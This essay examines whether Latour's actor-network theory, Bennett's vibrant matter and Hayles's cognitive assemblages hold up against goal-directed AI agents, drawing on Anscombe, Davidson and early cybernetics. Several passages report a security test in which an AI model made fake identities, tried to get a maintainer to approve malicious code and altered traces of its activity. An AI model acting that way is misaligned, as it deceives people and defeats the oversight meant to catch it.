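# Actor-network theory, vibrant matter and cognitive assemblages: what goal-directed AI shows about nonhuman agency

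## What counts as acting, from speed bumps to AI agents

Agency is the capacity to act. Most people would say that a person who shuts a window has it, but that a gust of wind that blows the same window shut does not. Philosophers have long asked what makes the difference. Since the 1980s several scholars, most of them outside philosophy departments, have argued that things other than people can act too, including some that have no minds.

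Bruno Latour (1947–2022), a French sociologist and philosopher of science, developed actor-network theory (ANT) in the early 1980s with the sociologists Michel Callon and John Law. Researchers using ANT explain events by tracing links among people and things, without deciding beforehand which of them can act.

In *Vibrant Matter* (2010), the American political theorist Jane Bennett argues that ordinary matter, such as metal, food or trash, has its own power to produce effects, and that political thought has been wrong to ignore this power.

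The American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles set out her theory of cognitive assemblages in *Unthought* (2017). In these assemblages, people and technical systems interpret information, pass it to one another and act on what they receive.

The three theories were all in print before anyone could give a computer an afternoon's work and leave it to work alone. People now do this routinely, and the programs pursue goals in a fairly plain sense of the word. Whether this supports or undermines the theories depends on what acting is, and two well-developed accounts of acting already existed.

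### Acting for a reason

English-speaking philosophers usually hold that an action is something a person does with an intention or for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Agency* calls this the standard conception and credits its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson.

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Suppose a man knocks a cup off a table and someone asks him why. If he says "I was startled", he gives the cause of the movement but not a reason for making it. If he says "I did not know I was doing that", he denies that the question applies. If he says "For no particular reason", he accepts the question but has little to offer in reply.

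An action can be described in many ways, and the question "Why?" may apply under one description but not another. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man works a pump handle. He is moving his arm, pumping water and refilling a house's water supply, and because someone has poisoned the water, he is also poisoning the people who live there. If asked why he is moving his arm, he will say that he is pumping, and if asked why he is pumping, he will say that he is filling the tank. Each answer describes the same movement in terms of a wider aim. But if he knows about the poison and says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, he gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so the poisoning seems not to be intentional. Anscombe went on to ask whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so.

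Davidson agreed that acting intentionally is acting for a reason, but held that the reason must also cause the action. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which reprints papers he published from 1963 on, he analyzed a reason as a "pro attitude", such as a desire, paired with a belief that the action will serve it. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will give it. Davidson required a cause because a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but for a different reason. To adapt one of his examples, James may want to please his mother and know that she likes him to go to church, but go because he wants to hear the music. Both reasons fit what he did, but only his wish to hear the music caused it.

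Davidson drew a test of agency from this: a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under at least one description. Someone who deliberately empties his cup, thinking it holds tea, performs an action when he spills coffee, even though he never meant to spill coffee. If somebody else jogs his arm and the coffee spills, he has performed no action. For Davidson, causation can extend responsibility from an act to its results. A man who poisons a grapefruit has killed whoever dies of eating it, and nobody would count the grapefruit as a second killer. But causation cannot explain what makes something an act in the first place.

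The standard view leaves room for dispute about who can qualify as an agent. Davidson held that only creatures with language have the necessary beliefs and desires, whereas Anscombe spoke of intention in animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers think that simple organisms act without representing anything, and treat intentional action as one important kind of agency among several. The same entry mentions a very broad sense in which agency is "virtually everywhere", since whatever enters into a causal relation acts on something. Philosophers usually set that sense aside. Critics and defenders of Latour and Bennett argue, among other things, about how close the two come to it.

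### Purpose as feedback

The second account does not refer to reasons. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed to study any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs. The idea had a military background. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Their short essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

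They first defined behavior as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. They admitted that this was too broad to be useful, so they narrowed it in steps.

- Behavior is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and *passive* if it does not, as when someone throws a stone.
- Active behavior is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to something else. A clock fails here, because its hands move in an orderly way toward no final condition. A gun fails too: people use it for their purposes, but hitting a target is not intrinsic to how it works. A torpedo that seeks its target passes.
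- Purposeful behavior is *teleological* if negative feedback controls it, that is, if signals from the goal correct the object's error as it goes along.
- Feedback behavior is *predictive* if the object responds to where the goal will be. An amoeba follows a source to where it is now, while a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be.

The evidence that one scheme could cover animals and machines came partly from medicine. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target in much the same way. This likeness led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

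The definition of purpose in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" relies heavily on the phrase "may be interpreted", which the paper concedes is vague. The paper also says that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, but then makes a separate class for purposeful behavior without it, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast to correct on the way. By the end, the firm notion is the narrower one of behavior controlled by its own error. A target-seeking torpedo meets that definition even though it cannot answer Anscombe's question "Why?"

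### Four cases

A speed bump, a thermostat, a route planner and an AI agent span most of the range between a simple physical object and a colleague.

A **speed bump** is a raised strip across a road. Drivers brake for it because hitting it fast gives them a jolt and perhaps damages the suspension. The bump has no sensor or source of energy, and the force of the jolt comes from the car. Its behavior is therefore passive in the 1943 scheme, which classifies only active behavior as purposeful or not. It is the same height for every vehicle, including ambulances. On Davidson's account, the bump is no more an agent than the grapefruit is, and the officials who ordered it slow the traffic. But if a road crew removes the bump, drivers speed up again, even if the officials still want them to go slowly. Latour gave this example considerable weight.

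A **thermostat** measures one quantity, the temperature of a room, and applies one fixed rule. With a setting of 20 °C, a typical design turns the heating on when the reading falls to about 19.5 °C and off when it reaches about 20.5 °C. If someone opens a window in January, feedback keeps the boiler running for longer, but the device has no representation of the window or of what the room will be like in an hour. Rosenblueth and colleagues never mention thermostats, but by their definitions a heating system with a thermostat is purposeful, uses feedback and does not predict. This is true only of the whole system, which is active because it includes the boiler. A thermostat alone just controls energy that comes from somewhere else, which they class as passive. Whether an object counts as active therefore depends on where the observer draws its boundary, which matters a great deal to theories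 about people and things acting together.

A **route planner** uses a map stored as a network of junctions and stretches of road, each with an expected travel time. The program repeatedly extends the quickest partial route from the starting point until the quickest one ends at the destination. Suppose it finds a route of 22 minutes over a bridge, and the next best is 27 minutes by the ring road. If the bridge closes, the program removes that stretch, searches again from the car's current position, and shows the ring road. It compares predicted journeys before the car has made any of them. A *planner*, as the word is used here, is a system that uses a model of the world to compare possible courses of action by their predicted results. The 1943 scheme has orders of prediction, but no class for choosing among alternatives. The route planner still needs a user to supply the destination and a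 driver to steer, and its search can't take account of anything missing from the map.

An **AI agent** is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task someone has given it, working through many steps with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, builds its test agents by joining a model to a "scaffold", a program that gives the model tools and manages the exchange between them (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why the shop's website sometimes charges customers twice, and to fix it. The model reads the request and produces a command, perhaps to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result, the model uses the result to produce another command, and the cycle repeats. The agent may reproduce the fault, write a repair, find that the repair breaks something else, and try a different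 one, although the owner specified only the outcome.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so a task of several hours is one that would take a person that long. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster. METR's best-known figure is the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented METR's latest results in November 2026, adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models do worse where success is hard to check. METR had them design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none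 of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

AI agents sometimes pursue their goals in unwelcome ways. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute on Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. To reach its assigned goal, the model looked up the people who maintained some software, created several fake identities and tried to get one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered traces of its earlier activity to make them look harmless. Fourie takes this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach its assigned goal.

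That story is hard to tell without words for intention, and the agent can supply some of them itself. When asked why it changed a certain file, it will give a reason, often a sensible one. This seems to pass Anscombe's test, but the case of the man at the pump raised doubt about whether his own word settles the matter. Davidson sharpens that doubt, which applies to people as well as AI agents, by pointing out that a reason can fit an action perfectly without having caused it. The agent's explanation may therefore be true, or it may be plausible but unrelated to why the file was changed.

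### Two rival answers

One response is that AI has proved Latour, Bennett and Hayles right. Critics long objected that things have no aims and that only people really act. But AI agents now pursue an outcome for hours, abandon plans that fail and take steps that no person chose, and their contribution is hard to separate from that of the tools, data and human requests they work with. On this reading, the critics were wrong to reserve action for humans, and the scholars who refused to do so decades ago had the better theory.

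The rival answer is that the arrival of AI agents cannot confirm a theory that already counted the speed bump as an actor, because its claims would be the same if they had never arrived. The more serious problem, on this view, is that a notion of agency that applies to the bump and the AI agent in the same way, without kinds or degrees, is too flat to distinguish a thermostat from a planner. That distinction may be what people most need to know about AI.

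Latour, Bennett and Hayles meant different things by agency, so the two answers may not apply equally to all three. An objection that holds against one could fail entirely against another.

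## Latour's actants: anything that makes a difference counts as an actor

In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour (2005) defines an actor as anything that changes a state of affairs by making a difference. An actor needs neither the reasons Davidson required nor the feedback the early cyberneticians required. To decide whether something is an actor, a researcher asks whether it makes a difference to what some other agent does, and whether some trial would let anyone detect that difference.

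Latour points out that hitting a nail with a hammer is a different activity from hitting it without one. The same goes for boiling water with and without a kettle, running a company with and without bookkeeping, and slowing a car with and without a speed bump. So the hammer, the kettle, the account books and the speed bump all count as actors, and Davidson's poisoned grapefruit would too.

Latour thought an object could be involved in an action without causing it outright, as a basket is when someone fetches provisions. It may allow, encourage, suggest or block the action, among many other possible relations. But philosophers use much the same comparison to identify causes, looking at what happens with and without something, so his notion of agency may be closer to plain causal influence than he suggests. He also denied that any actor, human or not, is where an action begins. He thought everyone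 who acts depends on other people and things, as a stage performer depends on the script, the lighting, the other players and the audience.

Latour often preferred the word *actant*. Lezaun (2017) explains in *Actor-Network Theory* that Latour and Callon wanted a term that did not suggest a person, and borrowed this one from Algirdas Julien Greimas, who studied how stories work. Greimas used it for a role in a story, as distinct from the character who fills it. In a fairy tale, a magic wand, a dwarf or a thought in the fairy's mind may fill the role of the hero's helper. In 1992, Latour and his colleague Madeleine Akrich defined an actant as whatever "acts or shifts actions", and action as a list of performances in trials. This means that people learn what an actant is by seeing what it does when tested.

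In Latour's later usage, an actor is an actant that somebody has given a shape. Suppose one writer says that imperialism strives for unilateralism, another that the United States wishes to leave the United Nations, and a third that George W. Bush wishes to leave it. Latour treats imperialism, the United States and Bush as different figures for the same actant, and he does not regard Bush as more concrete than the other two.

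Because Latour requires a trial, his definition does not count everything as an actor. He says that something that makes no difference and leaves no trace is not an agency. He had in mind his fellow sociologists, who often explained behavior by a force such as "society" or "culture" that works behind people's backs. He compared this to conspiracy theory. His definition therefore excludes hidden social forces but includes hammers. It does not separate minds from mechanisms, which was not its purpose.

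One reason Latour counted objects such as hammers as actors came from the primatologist Shirley Strum's study of baboons in Kenya. Strum found that baboons have to work hard to create their social world, with little to use except grooming, closeness and goodwill. Latour concluded that ties made of social skill alone decay quickly and need constant repair, and that human arrangements last longer and reach further because people hand part of the work to objects that can do it continuously. He thought a sociology that leaves out objects can explain baboons but not people.

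He also distinguished between a *mediator*, which changes what passes through it, and an *intermediary*, which does not. An intermediary's output can be predicted from its input, but a mediator's never can be with any reliability. The same thing can be either, depending on the occasion. A computer that works properly is an intermediary, however complicated it is inside, and it becomes a mediator when it breaks down. A dull conversation can be a long chain of mediators, because feelings and opinions may change at any point. Researchers using ANT expect to find mediators everywhere, and when they find an intermediary, they ask how much work it took to make it so dependable.

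This distinction does not fully match the test for an actor. A water pipe makes a large difference to a household, even though it delivers the water unchanged.

### Scallops that "refused"

Callon and Latour called their approach the sociology of translation before it became known as ANT. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) applied it to three marine biologists who tried to save the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany.

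Callon began by adopting a rule he called *generalized symmetry*. The sociologist David Bloor had already asked his colleagues to explain true and false scientific beliefs by the same sort of causes. Callon went further and asked observers to describe people and nature, fishermen and shellfish alike, in one vocabulary. He thought sociologists had been inconsistent, because they treated every scientific claim about nature as open to doubt but their own claims about society as settled, even though they argue about classes and norms as endlessly as scientists argue about nature. He did not insist on a particular vocabulary, and wrote that his own was no more or less valid than any other.

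By the early 1970s, starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had almost wiped out the scallop stock at nearby Brest. The stock at St Brieuc was doing somewhat better. Scallops there lose their coral, the roe that customers like, in spring and summer, so the boats stayed in port for half the year. At a conference in Brest in 1972, the three biologists reported on a trip to Japan. Growers there let scallop larvae attach to collectors hanging in the sea, out of reach of predators, and later sow the young shellfish on the seabed, where they grow for two or three years. Nobody knew whether the larvae of the French species, *Pecten maximus*, would anchor themselves to collectors.

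The biologists first made themselves indispensable, a step Callon calls *problematization*. In their reports, they wrote that the fishermen wanted a secure long-term income, other scientists wanted knowledge, and the scallops wanted to survive. They argued that none of these parties could succeed unless someone worked out whether the larvae anchor, so all of them needed the three biologists studying that question. Callon calls a point that everyone has to pass through an *obligatory passage point*.

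They then had to hold these allies in place and keep rivals away, which Callon calls *interessement*. For the larvae they used lines of collectors, each a fine net bag with a support inside. The bags held the young scallops and protected them from starfish. For the fishermen's representatives they used meetings and graphs of the shrinking stock, and for their colleagues, papers and talks.

*Enrolment* happens when the allies accept their roles. The larvae were the hardest to enrol. They anchored better in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tidal currents are weakest, and within five meters of the sea floor. Collectors filled with straw or broom let too little water through, and the scallops in them grew slowly. If the lines moved or rubbed together, the larvae let go. Callon describes this as negotiation with the scallops. The biologists then had to negotiate with other scientists.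 The number of larvae that anchored never reached Japanese levels, but colleagues were willing to accept it if the biologists acknowledged earlier work that had predicted the result. The fishermen's representatives agreed to everything without discussion.

Callon calls the next step *mobilization*. About a hundred larvae stood for all the scallops in the bay, just as a few delegates stood for the fishermen. He compares counting the larvae to counting votes. Three biologists in a lecture hall in Brest in November 1974 could say, on behalf of whole populations, that the scallops anchor and the fishermen want to restock the bay.

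The biologists then lost their allies. In later years their collectors stayed empty. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen took the scallops from the first, successful year, which were growing in a protected part of the bay. Other scientists grew skeptical, and so did the biologists' director and the work's funders.

Callon calls the whole process *translation*. It means moving others off their own course and onto yours, and also saying in your own terms what they want, so that you become their spokesman. He took the word from the French philosopher Michel Serres, who, according to Lezaun, held that a message always changes when it is passed on.

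The study makes a good case that the larvae belong in the explanation. The project depended on them as much as on the fishermen, and either could wreck it. A history of only the human parties would omit the empty nets, which did much to make the plan fail. But the study does not establish that the larvae and the fishermen did the same kind of thing. The fishermen took scallops that their own representatives had agreed to leave alone, and someone could have asked them Anscombe's question, "Why?", which nobody can ask a larva. Callon seems to have felt the difference, because he puts "refused" in quotation marks when he first writes that larvae might have refused to anchor, though he later drops the marks. Whether a difference in intentions should change the description became the main dispute between ANT's proponents and its critics.

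### Handing the work to things

Unlike the larvae, which were never anyone's tool, most of the nonhumans in Latour's own writing are artifacts, and he was interested in how people get them to do human work. *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992) starts with a handwritten note he saw on a door in Paris one freezing February. The note said that the *groom* (French for an automatic door-closer) was on strike and that people should, for God's sake, keep the door closed.

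Latour finds out what a thing does by imagining what people, or other things, would have to do if it were not there. Without hinges, anyone who wanted to enter a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again. With hinges, a gentle push is enough, but people forget to shut the door behind them. The owners could train every visitor, which is hopeless, or hire a porter, who costs money and may fall asleep. They could fit a strong spring, but it would slam the door in people's faces. A hydraulic closer is better, since it stores some of the energy of each person's push and releases it slowly. But Latour's little nephews and his grandmother could not open such a door unaided, and people carrying packages struggle with it too.

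Latour calls handing work over to a device *delegation*, and the behavior the device requires in return *prescription*. A door-closer takes over the porter's job and requires users to be strong and have their hands free. Latour thought sociologists who wondered what holds society together had looked only at people and their rules, and had missed the many things that make people behave.

Latour's account of the seat belt shows that delegation can be a struggle. One morning, in a bad mood, he decided to drive without his belt. The car flashed a light and sounded an alarm, and after twenty seconds he gave in. In the sequel he imagines, engineers connect the ignition to a sensor in the belt so that the car will not start until the driver has buckled up, he gets a mechanic to disconnect it, and the engineers respond with a belt that wraps itself around the driver when the door closes. Latour calls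 the engineers' side a *program of action*, here "IF a car is moving, THEN the driver has a seat belt", and the driver's side an *antiprogram*. A program of action is a series of goals, steps and intentions that someone can ascribe to an actant, and its parts may be divided between people and things. By the end, Latour says, he, the car, the engineers and the police are together making him moral.

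Latour discusses the speed bump most fully in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999) that revises his 1994 essay "On Technical Mediation". A university wants drivers to slow down on campus. Many ignore a sign about the students' safety, but they slow down for a speed bump to protect their suspension, a concern that is far more widespread in Latour's experience. From her window the chancellor sees cars going slowly, which is enough for her. This is translation, because the drivers' goal has changed from protecting students to protecting their cars. It is also delegation, because the bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman, does a police officer's work day and night after the engineers have gone home. Latour insists that the bump is not just matter, since it is "full of engineers and chancellors and lawmakers", whose wishes are mixed in with the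 gravel and paint.

He had also considered what would happen if such a device became more sophisticated. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, he describes slowing down on a freeway for a man in a yellow suit waving a red flag, and realizing as he passed that the man was a machine. He says engineers could give it electronic eyes so that it waved only when a car approached, make it wave faster when drivers did not obey, or add a mask of Margaret Thatcher. They could also replace it with something simpler, such as a plain flag, a sign or a speed bump.

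A machine that waves faster when cars fail to slow down is correcting its own error, which Rosenblueth and colleagues would put in a separate category, behavior controlled by feedback. Latour puts that change on the same scale as the mask. Both make the device more like a person, and engineers can move along the scale in either direction. He knew that some machines respond to results, but chose not to set them apart because the difference did not matter for his purposes.

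### The gun and the gunman

The chapter in *Pandora's Hope* also contains Latour's most careful argument about what happens when a person and a thing act together. He begins with two American slogans. Gun-control campaigners say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that guns don't kill people, people do. Latour admits that he exaggerates both positions. On the campaigners' view, the gun transforms whoever holds it, turning a decent citizen into a criminal. On the NRA's view, the gun is a neutral tool that carries out its owner's will, good or bad, and only makes the killing quicker.

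Latour restates both in terms of programs of action. An angry man wants revenge but is too weak to get it. This interrupts his program, so he makes a detour and picks up a gun, which has its own program. If he then does exactly what he meant to do, the NRA is right and the gun is an intermediary. If the gun's program replaces his, the campaigners are right and he is the intermediary. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which the two programs join and produce a goal that neither had before. For example, the man only wanted to injure someone, but with a gun in his hand, he wants to kill.

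Latour argues that the actor in that case is a hybrid, which he calls a citizen-gun or gun-citizen. The man is different because he is holding the gun, and the gun has changed from a sporting gun in a drawer into a weapon. Latour concludes that the various actants must share responsibility for the killing.

Latour then extends the argument to longer chains. A chimpanzee that can't reach a banana picks up a stick, finds it too blunt and stops to sharpen it. Latour says that the chimp plus the sharp stick *reach* the banana, using the plural verb because action is "a property of associated entities". He thinks newspapers are wrong to print that man flies, because flying takes planes, airports, launch pads and ticket counters. He credits even a B-52's flight to the U.S. Air Force rather than to the plane, and says that purposeful action belongs to institutions, not to objects or humans.

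Latour's argument is strong on results but weaker on goals. No part of an air force could fly a mission alone, so crediting only the pilot would be poor history. But the chimpanzee wanted the banana before it saw the stick, and nothing in the story suggests that the stick wanted anything. To show that goals also belong to the association, Latour relies on the gunman, whose goal changes when he picks up the weapon. That may well happen, but it is a factual claim about people with guns, and Latour illustrates it without giving evidence. Even if he is right, the new goal might still be the man's own, with the gun as one of its causes.

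Latour could reply that nonhumans have goals too. Agents can be human or nonhuman, he writes, "and each can have goals (or functions, as engineers prefer to say)". But this treats goals and functions as the same thing. A function is what something is for, and with artifacts somebody else has usually decided that. Goal-directed behavior adjusts to obstacles so that the outcome still comes about. A jammed gun still has the function of firing, but it does nothing about the jam. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already denied that a gun has any purpose of its own.

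Treating function and goal as the same thing did little harm for guns, hinges and concrete, because they have functions and no goals. The two are harder to equate in AI agents, which have both, and whose goals can differ from their functions. The function of the agent in the shop owner's case is, roughly, to carry out whatever task a user gives it. Its goal on a particular afternoon is to stop the double charges, and it keeps trying when a repair fails. In the security test that Fourie described, Mythos 5 created false identities while pursuing its assigned goal, and nobody had made that part of its function.

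Latour's diagram of the gun and the gunman also hides this difference. He says it doesn't matter which comes first, since the man may enlist the gun or the gun may enlist the man. But the usual stories about tools, as he describes them, always start with an agent that has a goal and meets an obstacle. The agent then searches for a way around it and seizes on something that will help, as a chimpanzee does when it looks for a stick. The stick does no searching, but Mythos 5 did when it looked for a person who could approve its code.

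### A rule for researchers or a claim about what exists

When Latour says that a gun acts, he could be telling researchers how to work or describing what the world is like. In *Actor–Network Theory and methodology* (2013; in print 2014), the sociologist Edwin Sayes examines many statements by ANT's leading figures to find out what they meant by nonhuman agency, and stresses that these statements belong to a method.

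David Banks, who reviewed the paper for The Society Pages, quotes it at length. Sayes finds that nonhumans do four things in ANT. They make lasting human societies possible. Banks's example is a worn hiking trail, which guides walkers even when no park official is present. They also act as mediators, and they belong to moral and political associations without necessarily having morals of their own. Finally, they bring together actions from different times and places. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road system, is long dead, but Banks notes that his work still disrupts people's commutes. None of this requires intention or free will. Sayes calls the result a "minimal conception of agency", since it covers every entity that makes a difference to another.

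On this reading, symmetry is advice to researchers not to decide before they start which things matter, or how much. They may still find and report that a gun mattered greatly in one case and hardly at all in another. Sayes admits that this limits ANT, which cannot then give a general account of how humans and nonhumans differ from one time or place to another.

Latour often spoke of ANT in this way. In *On recalling ANT* (1999), he calls it "a method and not a theory", and a crude one, for learning from actors without deciding in advance what they can do. In *Reassembling the Social*, he denies ever wanting to establish an "absurd" symmetry between humans and nonhumans. He notes that two-month-old babies can already tell intentional movements from unintentional ones, and accepts that the difference is real. He objects only to turning it into a divide that puts people in one science and things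 in another. *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT* (2014), a short note on his website, calls Sayes's review of the subject "very balanced".

But Latour did not always treat ANT as only a method. In *On recalling ANT*, he conceded that the sociologist Michael Lynch had a point in suggesting that its proper name was "actant-rhizome ontology", an ontology being an account of what exists. The same essay describes intentionality as something actants are provided with when they connect to what circulates around them. Neither this description nor the statement that action is not a property of humans offers much guidance for fieldwork. *Working with Substance*, an essay on ANT and material things, takes the approach to mean that entities have no inherent qualities and are effects of the networks they belong to.

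Latour's debt to Greimas makes it easy to slide from one reading to the other. For *The Pasteurization of France*, Latour went through fifty years of three scientific journals and recorded how their writers described and linked Louis Pasteur, microbes, farmers and hygienists. Lezaun points out that tracing the role of "Pasteur" in a set of texts differs from explaining how the real Pasteur became powerful, and that by the end the book seems to have done both. A text can assign action to anything, so it takes further evidence to show that the thing acted.

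If symmetry is a rule, researchers following it assume neither that an AI agent differs from a thermostat nor that it doesn't. AI agents could make this rule more useful, but they could not make it true, because advice is neither true nor false. If ANT is instead a claim that things get all their powers from their connections, facts about AI could count for or against it. Latour's explicit statements favor reading ANT as a rule, but his account of the gunman depends on the claim.

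### The four cases

All four cases from the previous section pass Latour's test. Without the speed bump, drivers go faster. If the thermostat fails, someone has to keep getting up to switch the boiler on and off, just as a porter would have to close a door. Without the route planner, the driver heads for the closed bridge, and without the AI agent, the shop owner has to find the fault or pay a programmer to do it. In each case a trial reveals the difference the thing makes, so all four count as actors, and the test does not rank them.

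Latour's distinction between mediators and intermediaries helps a little more. A working thermostat is an intermediary, since anyone who knows the setting, the reading and whether the boiler is already on can predict what it will do next. It becomes a mediator if its sensor sticks at 15 °C, the house overheats and the family gathers around the dial. The route planner does far more computing, but it produces the same route whenever the map, travel times and destination are the same, so in ordinary use it is an intermediary too. It can become a mediator if it sends hundreds of drivers down a quiet street, because the residents may then demand a speed bump from the council.

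The speed bump is hard to classify. It is highly predictable, which suggests an intermediary, but it turns drivers' concern for students into concern for their suspension, and Latour plainly regarded it as a mediator. The AI agent is easily classified as a mediator, because the owner's one-sentence request is a poor guide to the dozens of commands that follow, and the agent may change the task as well as carry it out. ANT also suits the way an AI agent works. The model, the scaffold, the website's code and the owner's request all shape the result, so crediting the model alone with repairing the site would be a mistake, like saying that a B-52 flies by itself.

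So Latour's vocabulary does separate the AI agent from the thermostat, but by how well their inputs predict their outputs, not by whether either pursues a goal. It groups the route planner with the thermostat, although only the planner compares possible journeys, and it groups the AI agent with the broken computer.

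## The dispute over intentions: whether people and things can be described alike

Under Latour's test, something can be an actor without having goals, and by the early 1990s sociologists and historians of science were objecting to this. Few doubted that a faulty instrument can ruin an experiment, but they disagreed about whether the instrument's part could be described in the same terms as the experimenter's, when only the experimenter had intentions.

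### A dilemma about what things do

The most discussed attack came from two British sociologists, Collins and Yearley (1992). *Epistemological chicken* compared their colleagues' increasingly radical doubts to a game of chicken, and criticized Callon's study of scallops and Latour's essay on the door-closer. Collins and Yearley belonged to a school that studies how scientists come to agree, and they followed Bloor's rule of explaining true and false beliefs in the same way. They argued, in a passage Lezaun quotes, that this rule "requires a human-centered universe". Suppose some biologists think that scallop larvae will anchor to collectors and others think they won't. A sociologist who wants to treat both sides alike can't say the first group won because the larvae anchored, since that is the point in dispute. She has to look at what the people did, such as whose results they trusted and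 when they stopped arguing.

Pickering (1993), in *The Mangle of Practice*, restates their case against ANT as a dilemma. If a sociologist writes about scientists' accounts of what things do, she has to explain those accounts socially, because people produce them, and her explanation leaves out the things themselves. If she writes about what the things really do, she can only repeat what scientists tell her, because they have the instruments and concepts for finding that out and she doesn't. When Callon reports that larvae anchor best where the currents are weak, he presumably learned this from the same biologists whose rise and fall he is trying to explain.

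Collins and Yearley thought that actor-network theorists had in effect chosen to repeat what scientists say, resulting in "a prosaic view of science and technology". Callon and Latour took this as an accusation that they were returning to naturalism and technical determinism, roughly the ideas that nature settles scientific disputes and that machines shape society by a logic of their own.

The dilemma is serious for anyone explaining why scientists came to believe something, but it is a weaker objection to the broader claim that things act. A historian of the Black Death can safely rely on bacteriologists' account of how plague spreads, because she is explaining the deaths and not the bacteriology. Similarly, someone studying how a firm uses an AI agent can accept engineers' measurements of what the agent can do, unless she wants to explain the measurements themselves.

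The historian Simon Schaffer had made a different complaint in a 1991 review of *The Pasteurization of France*. He accused Latour of hylozoism, the doctrine that all matter is alive. Latour had wanted to spread the credit for Pasteur's success among many allies, including the microbes. Schaffer replied that Latour had instead restored Pasteur "to the status of a miracle-worker", since a man who can win microbes over as allies must have remarkable powers. Schaffer also thought Latour had played down the experimental work. Lezaun agrees that early ANT treated experiments mainly as trials of strength and took little interest in how ambiguous their results can be.

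The charge of hylozoism is wrong if taken literally, because lifeless things can pass Latour's test. It is fairer as a criticism of his verbs, since evidence that a microbe kills sheep does not show that it can form an alliance with Pasteur.

### Studying how people attribute intentions

Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, rejected the choice that Collins, who taught at the University of Bath, and Yearley had offered them. Lezaun quotes them as saying they had never been interested in giving "a social explanation of anything". They wanted to explain society itself, and counted things, facts and artifacts among its major components.

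They also held that researchers must not start by assuming the usual split between action, which belongs to people, and behavior, which is all that things have. Researchers can instead study how people attribute intentions to something or withdraw them. For example, a court may treat a fatal swerve as deliberate until a doctor testifies that the driver was having a seizure. The court then reclassifies the same arm movement from action to behavior.

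Pickering traces this reply to semiotics, the study of signs and texts. In a text, agents can appear, disappear and change places. A scientific paper can present a particle as real on one page and as a quirk of the equipment on the next, and an analyst can follow the changes without deciding whether the particle exists.

Researchers could easily apply this method to AI agents. One person might say that Mythos 5 tried to deceive a maintainer in the security test Fourie described, while another might say that a program produced deceptive text. Researchers could trace who prefers each description and why, but the method could not show which description was correct.

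Pickering had a similar worry. ANT attracted him because it attended to what machines and substances do, and he thought its founders were retreating to what texts contain. At a seminar, he heard Latour answer Schaffer with a close reading of a single memoir by Pasteur. Pickering admitted that he wasn't sure he understood Callon and Latour's position, and suspected that many of their critics and admirers didn't either.

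Bloor later joined the attack with his article "Anti-Latour". Latour (1998), in *For Bloor and Beyond*, acknowledged a debt to Bloor but said that ANT could not adopt his approach unchanged, because that approach rested on an "impossible definition of the social world".

In *What's (not) in the mind of scientific agents?*, Taylor (1997) objected to how ANT describes people. He compared it to behaviorism, which explains what an animal does with as little reference as possible to what goes on in its head. In Callon and Latour's stories, he argued, scientists gather resources and resist one another, but they hardly ever imagine what might happen next. He pictured an American football team whose players know only that they must move the ball up the field against resistance. Because none of them anticipates what teammates or opponents will do, they would fail to score against most teams.

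When Taylor raised the charge of behaviorism with Latour in 1993, Latour answered that he assumed a minimal psychology as a matter of method, so that agents could show researchers how they think. Taylor was not satisfied, because a method also shapes how its users think about agents. He also suspected that Callon and Latour assumed so little psychology because they did not want class interests or other social forces to explain what scientists do, and a scientist's mind with almost nothing in it has no room for such forces.

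Taylor's football players have a goal but can't look ahead, so they resemble a thermostat more than a route planner. If his criticism is fair, ANT's descriptions leave out the difference between simple feedback and planning, even for people.

### Pickering's exception for intentions

Pickering wanted to keep nonhuman agency and give up only part of the symmetry. He used *material agency* to mean the capacity of instruments, machines and substances to do things that no person fully controls. He avoided Collins and Yearley's dilemma by looking at research while it is still going on. At that stage nobody knows what a new device will do, so scientists have no advantage over sociologists. Scientists have to find out by adjusting the device, much as someone might tune a radio without knowing what the signal will be like. For example, the Wassermann test for syphilis at first gave a positive result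 in only 15 to 20 percent of confirmed cases, but this rose to 70 to 90 percent after many people had worked on it. A sociologist can follow such work without relying on the explanations scientists give afterward.

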